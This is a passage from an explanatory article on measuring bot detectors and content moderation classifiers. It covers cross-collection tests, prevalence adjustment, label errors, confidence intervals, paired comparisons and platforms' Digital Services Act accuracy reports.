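| Gilani-2017 | 0.78 | 0.52 |
| RTbust-2019 | 0.76 | 0.53 |
| Caverlee-2011 | 0.71 | 0.57 |
| Yang-2013 | 0.83 | 0.62 |
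| Midterm-2018 | 0.77 | 0.77 |
| Cresci-2015 | 0.78 | 0.83 |
| Cresci-2017 | 0.75 | 0.84 |

Hays and colleagues attribute the good results in the last three to shared accounts or similar collection methods. Cresci-2015 and Cresci-2017 contain the same bought followers.

On Yang-2013, the forest's accuracy was 32%, although calling every account human would have scored 91%. Together with the balanced accuracy, this implies that the forest caught about 99% of the bots but wrongly flagged about three-quarters of the humans. It had been trained on the other ten collections, which hold twice as many bots as humans, and this made it more likely to label accounts as bots. A higher threshold for that label might have prevented some of the errors.

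These forests used only four facts about each account and were mediocre even on familiar collections, so a detector that also reads posts or examines networks might transfer better. Hays and colleagues think it implausible that elaborate models in general would do so, and they have some evidence that the collections themselves are the problem. A small decision tree identified which of seven collections a spam account came from with a balanced accuracy of 0.75, compared with about 0.14 for guessing. Failures on other collections mean that a near-perfect score on one collection is very weak evidence that a detector works elsewhere. They don't measure how badly it would do on Twitter, because none of the collections is a random sample of the platform.

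### Leaving out one type of bot

Echeverría and colleagues earlier ran a similar test on types of bot. They collected more than 1.5 million bots of about 20 types, including accounts that posted only quotations from *Star Wars* novels, and over a million presumed humans. In one experiment, they took 500 bots from each of 14 types and an equal number of humans. They trained a classifier on all but one type, measured its recall on the type left out, and repeated this 100 times for each type.

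Average recall on the bot types missing from the training data was 57.5%, compared with an accuracy of about 94% when training included every type. The two figures may not be strictly comparable, because the 94% barely varies from type to type, which suggests that it describes the whole test set, including humans. A further experiment gives a clean comparison, because the researchers added examples of a bot type to the training data and measured how recall on that type changed.

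| Type of bot | No examples | 8 examples | 32 examples | 256 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One group of bots that imitate real users | 0.8% | 72.0% | 94.9% | 98.3% |
| One group of traditional spammers | 1.7% | 10.5% | 49.4% | 81.6% |
| Spammers of job offers | 4.0% | 85.3% | 96.6% | 99.5% |
| Bots caught by honeypots | 80.0% | 79.9% | 80.7% | 84.3% |
| Average of 13 types | 58% | 75% | 83% | 92% |

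A detector can thus miss nearly every bot of a new type, then learn to catch most of them from a few dozen examples. Leaving a whole type out of the training data is a harsh test for a platform whose reviewers find new examples every day, but a fair one for a researcher who downloads a finished detector and applies it to a new set of accounts without retraining it.

### What the scores on TwiBot-22 mean

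TwiBot-22 is one of the few large collections in which bots are a minority. Calling all its accounts human would be right 86% of the time, and none of the detectors that Feng and colleagues tested on it reached 80% accuracy. The trivial baseline has to come from the test data, which have a different mix of bots and humans, so the 86% figure doesn't show that the detectors all did worse than that baseline.

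The paper doesn't give the mix of the test data, but its scores reveal it. If a detector's accuracy and F1 are known, then

true positives as a share of all test accounts = F1 × error rate / (2 × (1 − F1))

One older method in the comparison had an accuracy of 30.4% and an F1 of 0.453. These scores imply that its true positives made up 28.8% of the test accounts, so at least that many were bots. Another method, NameBot, which uses only usernames, had an accuracy of 70.6% and an F1 of 0.005. It found almost no bots, and the ones it missed were among its errors, which made up 29.4% of the accounts. At most about 29.5% of the accounts were therefore bots.

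MAG-Bot's test set, which Zhao and Qi took from the original test data, supports the same answer. It contains 421 of the 2,000 bots and 164 of the 2,000 humans they sampled. Scaled up to the full collection, those counts would become about 29,500 bots and 70,500 humans, for a total of 100,000 test accounts, the number Qian and colleagues used for CSC. By the same calculation, only about 8% of the training accounts are bots. Feng and colleagues describe their division of the data as random, but a random division of a million accounts would have left about 14% bots in each part.

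The next table compares classifiers' scores on the test data with those of two rules that use no information about the accounts. BotRGCN is a neural network that uses the links between accounts, and LightGBM is a standard program that combines decision trees.

| | Accuracy | F1, bots | ROC area |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flag nobody | 71% | 0 | 0.50 |
| Flag everybody | 29% | 0.45 | 0.50 |
| BotRGCN, 2022 | 79.7% | 0.575 | not reported |
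| BotRGCN, run again in 2026 | 66.9% | 0.577 | 0.776 |
| LightGBM, 2026 | 63.3% | 0.567 | 0.778 |
| CSC, 2026 | 72.5% | 0.596 | 0.781 |

CSC is less than two percentage points more accurate than flagging nobody, and the other eight methods it was compared with are less accurate than flagging nobody. CSC is still better than its accuracy suggests. Its ROC area is far above that of random guessing, and Qian and colleagues chose its threshold to maximise F1, which lowers accuracy. The threshold makes a large difference to F1, which was 0.594 for CSC but 0.436 for a version that ranked accounts identically and used a fixed threshold of 0.5.

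Progress on this collection has been small. The highest F1 in the 2022 comparison was 0.587, only 0.009 below CSC's, although the two teams used different procedures. On TwiBot-20, CSC reached an accuracy of 86.7%, an F1 of 0.883 and a ROC area of 0.933. Flagging every account in TwiBot-20 gives an F1 of about 0.72, and classifying accounts only by whether they are verified gives 0.86.

Comparing accuracy between the two collections understates how much harder TwiBot-22 is. Feng and colleagues report that performance was on average only 2.7% lower on TwiBot-22 than on TwiBot-20, but the trivial baseline's accuracy is about 15 points higher on TwiBot-22. The accuracy of RGT, one of their best methods on TwiBot-20, fell from 86.6% on that collection to 76.5% on TwiBot-22. RGT made about 70% fewer errors than the baseline on TwiBot-20 and about 20% fewer on TwiBot-22, and its F1 fell from 0.88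 to 0.43.

### Restating a result at the platform's prevalence

A reader can convert a result from a balanced test into an estimate for a platform. In one such test, the best classifier that Echeverría and colleagues trained on their larger data set flagged 30,152 of 31,162 bots and 344 of 31,505 humans.

1. Calculate the two error rates within the classes. Recall is 30,152 / 31,162, or 96.8%, and the false positive rate is 344 / 31,505, or 1.09%.
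2. Apply them to the platform's mix. Among the example platform's 100,000 accounts, the classifier would flag about 3,870 of the 4,000 fakes and 1,048 of the 96,000 genuine accounts.
3. Calculate the other measures from these new counts.

| | Balanced test | 4% prevalence |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 97.8% | 98.8% |
| Precision | 98.9% | 78.7% |
| F1 | 0.98 | 0.87 |

Readers can recalculate precision for the platform's mix even if the paper doesn't give the false positive rate. A precision of 95% means 19 bots for every human among the flagged accounts. If the test set had one bot per human and the platform has one bot for every 24 humans, the ratio among flagged accounts on the platform falls to 19 / 24, or 0.79 bots per human, which is a precision of 44%.

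Restating the TwiBot-22 results at 4% prevalence changes the detectors' ranking by F1. With 29% bots in the test data, CSC's scores imply a recall of about 69% and a false positive rate of about 26%, while BotRGCN's scores from 2022 imply about 47% and 7%. At 4% prevalence, CSC would have a precision of about 10% and an F1 of 0.17, and BotRGCN would have a precision of about 23% and an F1 of 0.31. This calculation keeps both thresholds fixed, so it doesn't establish that BotRGCN is the better detector. An operator who knew that bots were rare would raise CSC's threshold, and we would need CSC's full curve to tell which detector would then be ahead.

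Like the Rogan-Gladen correction, the calculation assumes that only the class mix changes, not the kinds of bot or human. This assumption can fail badly, as it does for the rule that flags every unverified account. On TwiBot-20 the rule catches all the bots and wrongly flags about 40% of the humans, so its restated precision at 4% prevalence is about 9%. But TwiBot-20 grew outwards from famous accounts, so its humans are unusually likely to be verified. In TwiBot-22 only 95,398 of the million accounts are verified, so the rule would wrongly flag at least 89% of the humans. Its precision at 4% prevalence would then be at most 4.5%, barely above the 4% expected from picking accounts at random.

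New types of bot cause a similar error in recall. If all the fakes in the worked example were bots of an unfamiliar type and recall fell to 57.5%, the classifier would catch 2,300 of the 4,000 instead of 3,870. A restated result therefore shows how the classifier would perform if the platform's accounts resembled those in the test. Restating corrects the most predictable distortion, but checking for the others requires a labelled sample from the platform.

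### Copies on both sides of the split

Restating the results for the platform's mix can't fix a test that includes accounts the detector was trained on. This happens when researchers oversample the rare class (add copies of its accounts) before they set aside the test data.

Suppose a team takes the example platform's 100,000 accounts and includes each of the 4,000 fakes 24 times, so that both classes have 96,000 entries. It then sets aside a random fifth for testing. Almost every fake in the test set has an identical copy in the training data. A program that memorised the fakes in the training data and flagged only those would score about 100% on accuracy, precision and recall, but it would not catch any new fake accounts.

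Even two copies of each fake would cause much of the harm, because about 80% of the fakes in the test set would have a copy in the training data. SMOTE, a popular method that creates artificial examples by blending similar real ones, causes a milder form of the same problem, because a test example may be a blend of accounts used in training. Researchers can avoid this by dividing the data first and oversampling only the training part. In cross-validation, they have to repeat this for every division of the data.

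Merging collections can have the same effect. The PAN-2019 collection includes accounts from Cresci-2015, Cresci-2017 and Caverlee-2011, so a detector trained on it has been trained on many of the accounts in the other three. *BotPercent* (2023), which estimates the share of bots in Twitter communities, merges several collections for training and uses account IDs to keep any account from appearing in both the training and the test data. But different accounts that one operator has set up from the same template can still be split between the two. To prevent this, the researcher has to put the whole group in either the training or the test data, as Echeverría and colleagues did.

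### Wrong labels

Wrong labels lower Detector A's apparent recall most when fakes are rare, and the same is true for a perfect detector. Suppose that 1% of 100,000 accounts are bots and that annotators mislabel 1% of the genuine accounts as bots. The test set then contains 1,000 real bots and 990 genuine accounts labeled as bots. A perfect detector flags only the real bots, so the 990 mislabeled accounts count as missed bots. Its measured recall is 1,000 / 1,990, or about 50%.

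| Prevalence | Real bots | Humans labelled as bots | Measured recall of a perfect detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50,000 | 500 | 99.0% |
| 4% | 4,000 | 960 | 80.6% |
| 1% | 1,000 | 990 | 50.3% |
| 0.1% | 100 | 999 | 9.1% |

The opposite mistake matters much less. If annotators labelled 1% of the bots as human, the perfect detector's measured precision would be 99% at any prevalence. On a balanced test set, both mistakes barely change the measured scores, so a team that moves to a realistic test set may see recall collapse and wrongly blame the detector.

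Wrong labels also make good and bad detectors look more alike. At 1% prevalence, if Detector A's errors were unrelated to the annotators', its measured recall would be about 41%, and the perfect detector's lead over it would shrink from 20 points to 9.

Real labels are probably wrong more than 1% of the time. TwiBot-22's final labels agreed with experts on 90.5% of a set of accounts the experts had labelled. That is better than the 80% standard Feng and colleagues cite for TwiBot-20, but if 14% of those accounts were bots, labelling every account human would have agreed with the experts 86% of the time. When the team left out one of the programs that helped produce the labels, about 5% of all labels changed. Most of the changes were to bots, the rare class, 39% of which were relabelled as humans.

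Three of those labelling programs used the same types of neural network as some of the detectors under test, namely GCN, GAT and R-GCN. The three most accurate detectors on TwiBot-22 were, in order, BotRGCN, which is built on R-GCN, GAT and GCN. They may have scored well partly because they make the same mistakes as the labelling programs. Shared mistakes are unlikely to be the whole explanation, because detectors that use links between accounts also scored highest on TwiBot-20, where people did most of the labelling. Testing the same detectors on a large set of accounts labelled only by people would show how much of their lead comes from shared mistakes.

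## Sampling error when positives are few

A representative test set with perfect labels can still give a poor estimate of recall if it contains few positives. A random sample of 1,000 accounts from the example platform contains about 40 fakes. Suppose Detector A flags 32 of these and 19 of the 960 genuine accounts, giving it an accuracy of 97.3% and a recall of 80%. Because recall is calculated from only the 40 fakes, catching two more would have raised it to 85%, while accuracy, which is calculated from all 1,000 accounts, would have risen by just 0.2 points.

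### The Wilson interval

A 95% confidence interval is a range calculated by a method that captures the true value in about 95% of samples. For a proportion, such as *k* fakes caught out of *n*, the Wilson interval is

(*k* + *z*²/2 ± *z* × √(*k*(*n* − *k*)/*n* + *z*²/4)) / (*n* + *z*²)

where *z* is 1.96 for a 95% interval. For 32 of 40 fakes:

(32 + 1.92 ± 1.96 × √(6.4 + 0.96)) / 43.84 = (33.92 ± 5.32) / 43.84

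A's recall is therefore between about 65% and 90%. *Performance uncertainty in medical image analysis* (2026) derives this interval as the set of all possible true recalls for which the observed 80% is within 1.96 standard errors of the true value. A standard error is the typical size of a sampling error.

The more familiar Wald interval calculates the standard error from the observed recall instead, which fails near 0% and 100%. If A had caught all 40 fakes, the Wald interval would run from 100% to 100%, showing no uncertainty, while the Wilson interval would start at 91%. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (Anglin, 2026) reports simulations in which Wald intervals for high proportions often captured the true value less than 90% of the time when *n* was below 50, and sometimes 60% or less.

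The right *n* is the number of positives for recall and the number of flagged cases for precision. The table gives intervals for A on the sample of 1,000.

| Measure | Accounts it depends on | Estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | all 1,000 | 97.3% | 96.1–98.1% |
| False positive rate | 960 genuine | 2.0% | 1.3–3.1% |
| Recall | 40 fake | 80% | 65–90% |
| Precision | 51 flagged | 63% | 49–75% |
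| F1 | 59 fake, flagged or both | 0.70 | 0.59–0.80 |
| Balanced accuracy | 40 fake and 960 genuine | 0.89 | 0.82–0.94 |
| MCC | all 1,000 | 0.69 | 0.59–0.80 |

The first four intervals are Wilson intervals. The interval for balanced accuracy combines the Wilson limits for recall and the false positive rate, and the interval for MCC is a large-sample approximation. F1 is not a proportion, so its interval comes from F-star, which is a proportion (32 of 59 accounts). The Wilson formula gives the two limits for F-star, and F1 = 2 × F-star / (1 + F-star) converts them to limits for F1.

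Anglin uses the bootstrap to estimate the uncertainty in F1. A computer draws 1,000 accounts at random from the test set, allowing repeats, and calculates F1 for them. It does this thousands of times and reports the interval containing the middle 95% of the scores. This interval is too narrow when there are few positives. When Anglin simulated samples of 30 to 100 cases, a tenth of them positive, the interval rarely contained the true F1 even 90% of the time. Adding one invented case to each cell of the confusion matrix before resampling largely solved the problem.

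All these intervals assume that the cases are independent. If the 40 fakes belong to eight campaigns of five accounts each, a detector that catches one account in a campaign will probably catch the others. Anglin recommends dividing *n* by 1 + ρ(*B* − 1), where *B* is the group size and ρ (rho) measures how similar results are within a group. With ρ at 0.5, the 40 fakes count as about 13, and a further correction for having only eight groups reduces that to 9. The interval for recall then runs from 48% to 95%. None of this accounts for wrong labels, which can shift the whole interval.

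### How many positives are enough?

Anglin also calculated how many positives a test needs for a given margin of error. The next table applies the results for 80% recall to random samples from two platforms.

| Margin on recall | Fakes needed | Accounts to label at 4% prevalence | Accounts to label at 0.1% prevalence |
|---|---|---|---|
| ±10 points | 61 | 1,525 | 61,000 |
| ±5 points | 245 | 6,125 | 245,000 |
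| ±2.5 points | 983 | 24,575 | 983,000 |

Halving the margin of error takes about four times as many labels. Researchers seem to pay little attention to sampling error. In an informal search of psychology articles that reported precision and recall or F1 for large language models, Anglin found that fewer than half gave any measure of uncertainty.

### Why recall costs more to audit than precision

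A platform that already runs a detector can reduce the number of labels it needs by sampling flagged and unflagged accounts separately. To estimate precision, reviewers only have to check a random sample of flagged accounts. If they check 400 of the 5,120 accounts that A flags and find 250 fakes, the 95% confidence interval for precision is 58% to 67%.

Estimating recall also requires an estimate of how many fakes A missed. These are among the 94,880 unflagged accounts, of which only 0.84% are fake, so a review of 1,000 would find about eight. The Wilson interval for 8 in 1,000 is 0.41% to 1.57%, or between 385 and 1,490 missed fakes on the whole platform. Even if the number of true positives were known to be 3,200, recall could be between 68% and 89%. This estimate is little more precise than the one from the mixed sample of 1,000.

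*Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act* (Wei, Zufall and Jia, 2023) sets a target of estimating the share of violations among unflagged content to within 20% of its true value. For A, meeting that target would take roughly 11,000 reviews of unflagged accounts, enough to estimate recall to within about three percentage points. Estimating precision to within three points would take fewer than 900 reviews of flagged accounts.

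### Sampling by score band

Wu and Resnick advise estimating prevalence by labeling cases from every part of the score range and weighting the results. The same method works for recall. Wei and colleagues apply it to the unflagged cases, taking a random sample from each band of scores. In the five-score version of Detector A, the unflagged accounts form two bands, with 4,240 scoring 0.09 and 90,640 scoring 0.004. Suppose reviewers check 170 accounts in the first band and 830 in the second.

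| Score | Accounts | Reviewed | Fakes found | Accounts each review represents | Estimated misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.09 | 4,240 | 170 | 16 | 24.9 | 399 |
| 0.004 | 90,640 | 830 | 4 | 109.2 | 437 |
| Total | 94,880 | 1,000 | 20 | | 836 |

The estimated recall is 3,200 / (3,200 + 836), or 79%. Without the weights, 20 fakes in 1,000 reviews would give estimates of 1,898 misses and 63% recall.

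This division of the reviews is close to the best possible, and gives as precise an estimate as reviewing about 1,430 randomly chosen unflagged accounts. Checking 500 accounts in each band would be no better than choosing 1,000 at random, because it puts too many reviews in the small band. The ideal number of reviews for a band is proportional to the band's size multiplied by the standard deviation of its labels, √(*p*(1 − *p*)), where *p* is the share of fakes in the band. Nobody knows *p* in advance, so Wei and colleagues suggest estimating it from a small pilot sample in each band. They add one invented positive and one invented negative to each pilot, so that a band in which reviewers happened to find no fakes still gets some reviews.

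Scores only help reviewers find missed fakes that the classifier gave intermediate scores. Half of A's misses are in the lowest band, and each one that reviewers find there adds 109 to the estimate. A second classifier that recognises different fakes could produce more useful bands. A poor classifier wastes reviews but does not bias the estimate, because people still decide which accounts are fake.

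The reduction in labeling therefore varies widely. Wei and colleagues simulated an audit of a keyword filter on 1.7 million comments from news sites, using a language model to form the bands. The filter had nearly 95% accuracy but only 33% recall. The best sampling plan needed about half as many labels as random sampling. *An AI-powered Tool for Central Bank Business Liaisons* (2025), from the Reserve Bank of Australia, reports a much larger gain in a simulated search for paragraphs about wages. With 600 labels, the standard deviation of the recall estimate fell from 0.034 to 0.014, an improvement that would otherwise take about six times as many labels. Low-scoring paragraphs were very rarely about wages, so few misses lay in the largest band.

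The central bank's paper calculates F1 by averaging the bands' F1 scores, which is a mistake. The correct method is to weight the counts of true positives, false positives and false negatives, then calculate F1 from the weighted totals. More elaborate methods change the sampling plan as labels come in. *Needle in a Haystack* (2020) found that methods that concentrate on the most informative cases needed fewer labels to estimate F1 than random or score-band sampling on five of six data sets.

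Wei and colleagues also estimated the share of personal attacks that moderators removed (recall) in six Reddit communities, using 400 labelled comments from each. For r/legaladvice, they put recall at 84%, with an interval of 81% to 86%. That interval looks far too narrow, because the 400 comments contained only six attacks. By the paper's calculation, it would take about 5,000 labels to estimate the share of comments that are attacks to within 20%. Treating the 400 as a simple random sample gives a recall of roughly 70% to 92%. Even this range overstates recall, because the calculation counts every removed comment as a personal attack.

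### Comparing two detectors on the same accounts

When two detectors classify the same accounts, the accounts on which they disagree show which is better. Suppose Detector B also classifies the sample of 1,000, with these results:

| | Both flag | Only A flags | Only B flags | Neither flags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 fake accounts | 15 | 17 | 1 | 7 |
| 960 genuine accounts | 1 | 18 | 1 | 940 |

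McNemar's test uses only the two middle columns. If A and B had the same recall, a fake that only one of them caught would be equally likely to be A's catch or B's, like a coin toss. With *b* cases one way and *c* the other, the test statistic is

*z* = (*b* − *c*) / √(*b* + *c*)

and a value beyond ±1.96 is significant at the 5% level. For the fakes, *z* is (17 − 1) / √18, or 3.8, so A's higher recall is very unlikely to be luck. For the genuine accounts *z* is 3.9, and B's lower false positive rate is equally convincing.

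A single test of accuracy on all 1,000 accounts would miss both differences and suggest that the detectors perform alike. A is right and B wrong on 18 accounts (17 fake and 1 genuine), while B is right and A wrong on 19 (1 fake and 18 genuine), which gives a *z* of 0.16 in B's favour.

When there are few disagreements, the choice of test version can determine whether a difference counts as significant. Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013), in *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*, give a medical example in which seven patients changed in one direction and one in the other. The formula above gives a *p*-value of 0.034, the chance of a split at least this uneven if there were no real difference. The "exact" test, which adds up coin-toss probabilities, gives 0.070. Fagerland and colleagues recommend the mid-*p* version, which subtracts the probability of the observed split from the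 exact result and gives 0.039 here. In 9,595 scenarios with no real difference, the mid-*p* test never raised false alarms more than 5% of the time. The exact test was so strict that it often missed real differences.

Testing fake and genuine accounts separately creates two opportunities for a significant result to arise by chance. For samples of up to 100 cases with a prevalence of 10% or less, Roldán-Nofuentes (2020), in *Compbdt*, recommends two separate tests, each with a stricter significance threshold. For other samples, he recommends testing both rates jointly first, and testing each one separately only if the joint test finds a difference. Some of his follow-up tests use the continuity-corrected McNemar test, which Fagerland and colleagues advise against in any situation because it is as overly conservative as the exact test.

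McNemar's test doesn't suit precision, because A and B flag different numbers of accounts, and it can't compare F1 or MCC. The paired bootstrap can compare any measure, as *Please, Don't Forget the Difference and the Confidence Interval* (2022) explains. It resamples the accounts as before, scores both detectors on the same resample, and records the difference. Because both detectors are scored on the same accounts, a resample with many difficult fakes lowers both scores, and much of that effect cancels out in the difference.

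On this sample, A's F1 is 0.15 higher than B's, with an interval of −0.02 to 0.32 from a large-sample approximation, which a bootstrap should roughly match. A's MCC is 0.11 higher, with an interval of −0.04 to 0.26. Both intervals include zero, so neither measure establishes that A is better, although the separate tests leave little doubt that A catches more fakes and B flags fewer genuine users. These two differences partly offset each other in F1 and MCC, and the net difference is too small to detect with 40 fakes.

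Many published improvements may be of this kind. *From Confusion to Clarity* (2026) compares a new text classifier with the second-best method on six tasks, using 10,000 paired resamples. The new method had the higher macro F1 on all six, but on three of them the interval for the difference included zero. Resampling the test cases also doesn't capture variation between runs. Running the same classifier again changed its scores by up to 1.8 points, which is larger than five of the six gains.

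Readers can't make a paired comparison from two published confusion matrices because the matrices don't show how far the errors overlap. *Asymptotic Properties of Matthews Correlation Coefficient* (2024) therefore compared two published predictors under a range of possible overlaps. In every case, the interval for the difference in MCC included zero or lay below it, so the new predictor's apparent lead was not significant. If researchers published each detector's decision on each test case, readers could measure the overlap directly.

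### Averaging F1 over cross-validation folds

Researchers with few positives often use cross-validation, where F1 depends on how they combine the results from the folds. *Apples-to-Apples in Cross-Validation Studies* (Forman and Scholz, 2010) gives a real example in which 15 of 1,504 documents were positive.

| Fold | Positives | True positives | False positives | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 3 | 0 | 100% |
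| 2 | 4 | 4 | 1 | 89% |
| 3 | 4 | 4 | 13 | 38% |
| 4 | 4 | 3 | 5 | 50% |

The average of the four F1 scores is 69%. Calculating F1 from the average precision and average recall gives 73%. Adding up the counts gives 14 true positives, 19 false positives and one false negative, for an F1 of 58%.

Forman and Scholz simulated ten-fold cross-validation a million times, using a classifier whose true F1 they had set, to find out which method is right on average. Calculating F1 from the summed counts was almost unbiased. Averaging the folds' F1 scores gave results that were too low, especially when only 1% or 2% of cases were positive. When a fold has one or two positives, missing one by chance lowers F1 more than catching an extra one raises it, so these errors don't cancel out. A single experiment can still err in the other direction, as the example above shows. *Data Leakage and Evaluation Issues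 in Micro-Expression Analysis* (2022) found the same downward bias on real data when testing a program that recognises fleeting facial expressions.

Folds in which the classifier flags nothing are also a problem, because their precision is 0/0. Some software scores these folds as zero, and some skips them. In a second example, a classifier caught 10 of 16 positives with no false alarms but flagged nothing in one fold. Its F1 was 77% from the combined counts, 67% when averaged across folds with the empty fold scored as zero, and 89% when averaged without that fold. Scoring empty folds as zero also favours classifiers that flag too much, because a few false alarms lower the average less than an occasional zero does.

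Combining the counts removes the bias but not the sampling error. In the first example the classifier caught 14 of 15 positives, and the Wilson interval for its recall runs from 70% to 99%.

For the ROC area, Forman and Scholz recommend the opposite: calculating it in each fold and averaging the results. Each fold has its own trained model, so a score of 0.6 in one fold may not mean the same as 0.6 in another. In an example with 38 positives, averaging across folds gave an area of 92%, but ranking all the scores together gave 80%.

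Every fold needs some positives for this to work, so researchers usually stratify the folds, making the share of positives in each as equal as possible. When the shares can't match exactly, a fold with an extra positive leaves one fewer in the training data, so the model gives slightly lower scores to the fold that should get higher ones. *Distributional bias compromises leave-one-out cross-validation* (2024) measured the effect in tests where the correct ROC area was 0.5. With five cases in each fold and 10% of cases positive, the measured area was below 0.45.

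## What platforms publish about their own classifiers

A platform can sample everything its users post and label as much of it as it can afford, which no outside researcher can do. For years, platforms published little about the results, but Meta has published a worldwide precision figure for its removals since December 2025. Since early 2026, EU rules have also required the largest platforms to report the accuracy, precision and recall of their automated moderation in a common format.

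### The European rules

The EU's Digital Services Act requires online services to publish regular reports on how they moderate content. Under Article 15(1)(e), the reports must include "indicators of the accuracy and the possible rate of error" of any automated tools. Very large platforms, those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, must report every six months. Article 42(2)(c) also requires them to break the indicators down by official EU language.

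The Act doesn't define accuracy. Wei and colleagues warned that platforms could therefore choose whichever measure made them look best, and argued that "accuracy" should mean precision and recall. In support, they cite the expert guidelines behind the EU's AI Act, which call accuracy only one measure and perhaps not the most suitable. They also link each kind of error to a right in the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights. A false positive interferes with freedom of expression, while a false negative can leave discriminatory content online. They point out that publishing the four counts in the confusion matrix would be enough.

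*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/2835* (2024) requires platforms to report accuracy, precision and recall separately for each type of moderation system, such as each classifier. Platforms enter these indicators in a spreadsheet template and must explain and justify each one in a column for contextual information. A second template, for written answers, requires a description of the method and a measure of exposure to forbidden content, such as its share of all views. It also lists other measures that platforms may discuss, including specificity and the false positive rate.

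However, the regulation contains no formulas. It doesn't specify how platforms should choose test cases, how many they should label, or who should label them. It also doesn't require the four counts or confidence intervals.

Another problem is that the regulation requires accuracy, precision and recall "for automatically removed content". If a platform tested only content that its software had removed, there would be no true or false negatives, so accuracy would equal precision, and recall would always be 100%. To calculate a meaningful recall, the platform has to look for violations among the content its software left up, and the regulation lets each platform decide where to look.

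Platforms had to start collecting data for the new templates on 1 July 2025, according to the European Commission's page for the regulation and its spreadsheets, *Implementing Regulation laying down templates concerning the transparency reporting obligations*. The first reports were due in late February 2026, according to the Commission's *Harmonised transparency reports under the DSA bring enhanced clarity* (2026), and cover the second half of 2025. Most of the large platforms published their next reports, for the first half of 2026, in August. The Commission's *How the Digital Services Act enhances transparency online* links to them.

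### The first set of figures

In *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms*, Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci (2026) examined the first reports from the eight largest social-media platforms in the EU and collected each platform's overall accuracy, precision and recall. YouTube reported its advertisements separately.

| Service | Accuracy | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
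| Facebook | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.52 |
| Instagram | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.73 |
| LinkedIn | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.87 |
| Pinterest | 0.92 | 0.96 | 0.93 |
| Snapchat | 0.84 | 0.94 | 0.95 |
| TikTok | 0.918 | 0.976 | 0.938 |
| X | 0.9884 | 0.998 | 0.9865 |
| YouTube, users' content | 0.9892 | 0.8635 | 0.0015 |
| YouTube, advertisements | 0.977 | 0.9627 | 0.9996 |

Facebook and Instagram share the highest accuracy in the table, 1.00, but Facebook has the second-lowest recall. By its own measurement, its automated systems missed 48% of violations. YouTube's systems for checking users' content had an accuracy of nearly 99% but found only 15 of every 10,000 violations. Nobody could have seen either result if the regulation had required platforms to report only accuracy.

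Not all platforms broke their figures down by language. Trujillo and colleagues found that Facebook and Instagram covered all 24 official languages and X covered 7. Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube reported by country instead, and Pinterest provided no breakdown, probably because its content is mostly visual. Trujillo and colleagues are inconsistent about LinkedIn, which they first list as reporting on 22 languages and later criticise for reporting by country. Snapchat explains in a contextual note that it doesn't generally track the language of content, so it used countries as a substitute.

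### Calculating the mix behind the figures

None of these measures is prevalence, but together they determine it if they come from the same confusion matrix. Write *p* for prevalence, *A* for accuracy, *P* for precision and *R* for recall, and count everything as a share of all test cases:

- True positives are *pR*, and false negatives are *p*(1 − *R*).
- Precision fixes the number of false positives for each true positive, so false positives are *pR*(1/*P* − 1).
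- The two kinds of error must add up to 1 − *A*.

Therefore 1 − *A* = *p*(1 − *R*) + *pR*(1/*P* − 1), which rearranges to

*p* = (1 − *A*) / (1 − 2*R* + *R*/*P*)

For Detector A, this gives 0.0272 / 0.68, or 4%, which is the true share of fakes on the example platform. The next table applies the formula to the platforms' figures. Several platforms seem to have rounded their figures to two decimal places, so the table also gives the range of prevalences that rounding allows.

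| Service | Implied prevalence | Range allowed by rounding | Trivial baseline | Reported accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | close to 0 | up to 1.0% | at least 99% | 100% |
| Instagram | close to 0 | up to 1.8% | at least 98% | 100% |
| YouTube, users' content | 1.08% | 1.08–1.09% | 98.92% | 98.92% |
| LinkedIn | 6.8% | 3–11% | 93% | 99% |
| YouTube, advertisements | 59% | 58–59% | 59% | 97.7% |
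| Pinterest | 74% | 63–86% | 74% | 92% |
| X | 75% | 74–76% | 75% | 98.8% |
| TikTok | 96% | 95–98% | 96% | 91.8% |
| Snapchat | 145% | at least 128% | none | 84% |

The accuracy of YouTube's software on users' content is the same, to four decimal places, as the trivial baseline of removing nothing. A million items with this mix would include about 10,800 violations. The software would catch about 16 of them and wrongly remove about 3 harmless items.

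That doesn't necessarily mean YouTube leaves almost all violations online. If YouTube counted only removals made without human involvement, every violation that its software detected and a moderator then removed would count as a miss. The same choice could partly explain Facebook's low recall. Counting this way would be a defensible reading of a rule about automated removals, but it would make recall a poor guide to how much forbidden content users see.

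The implied prevalence for Facebook is plausible for a platform's content as a whole. If at most 1% of items violate the rules, software with a recall of 52% and a precision of 96% would remove at most about half a per cent of content. The figures are too rounded to allow a closer estimate.

The implied figures for X, Pinterest and TikTok cannot describe everything their users post. A test set in which 75% or 96% of items break the rules probably consists of material that software, users or moderators had already flagged. Recall measured on such a set leaves out violations that nobody noticed. Such a set can also inflate precision. If all three of X's figures come from a test set with 75% violations, its precision of 99.8% would fall to about 63% where 1% of content breaks the rules. But if X measured precision on a random sample of its removals, the 99.8% reflects the platform's real mix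 of content and needs no adjustment.

TikTok's accuracy is below its trivial baseline, because a program that removed everything in a test set with 96% violations would be right more often than TikTok's systems were. TikTok may also define recall unusually. Social Media Today reported that in the second half of 2025 TikTok's automated systems acted on 93.8% of violating content without human review, the same figure as the recall in the table. *TikTok reports 189 million monthly users in the EU* (Drecksler, 2026) says that 94.1% of about 104 million removals in the following six months had no human review. If TikTok's "recall" is automation's share of removals, it excludes violations that neither software nor staff removed. That would also explain the high implied prevalence, because removed content consists mostly of violations.

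### Why Snapchat's figures cannot fit together

A prevalence of 145% is impossible, so Snapchat's three figures cannot all come from one confusion matrix. A simpler calculation confirms this. With a precision of 94%, 6% of flagged items are wrongly flagged, which is at most 6% of all items. With a recall of 95%, the classifier misses 5% of violations, which is at most 5% of all items. Errors can't exceed 11% of all items, so accuracy must be at least 89%, or 88% allowing for rounding, but Snapchat reported 84%.

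Averaging over several classifiers wouldn't explain the mismatch either. The limit applies to each classifier, so it also applies to their averages if all three averages use the same weights. Snapchat must have used different samples, weights or definitions for different measures, or made a mistake.

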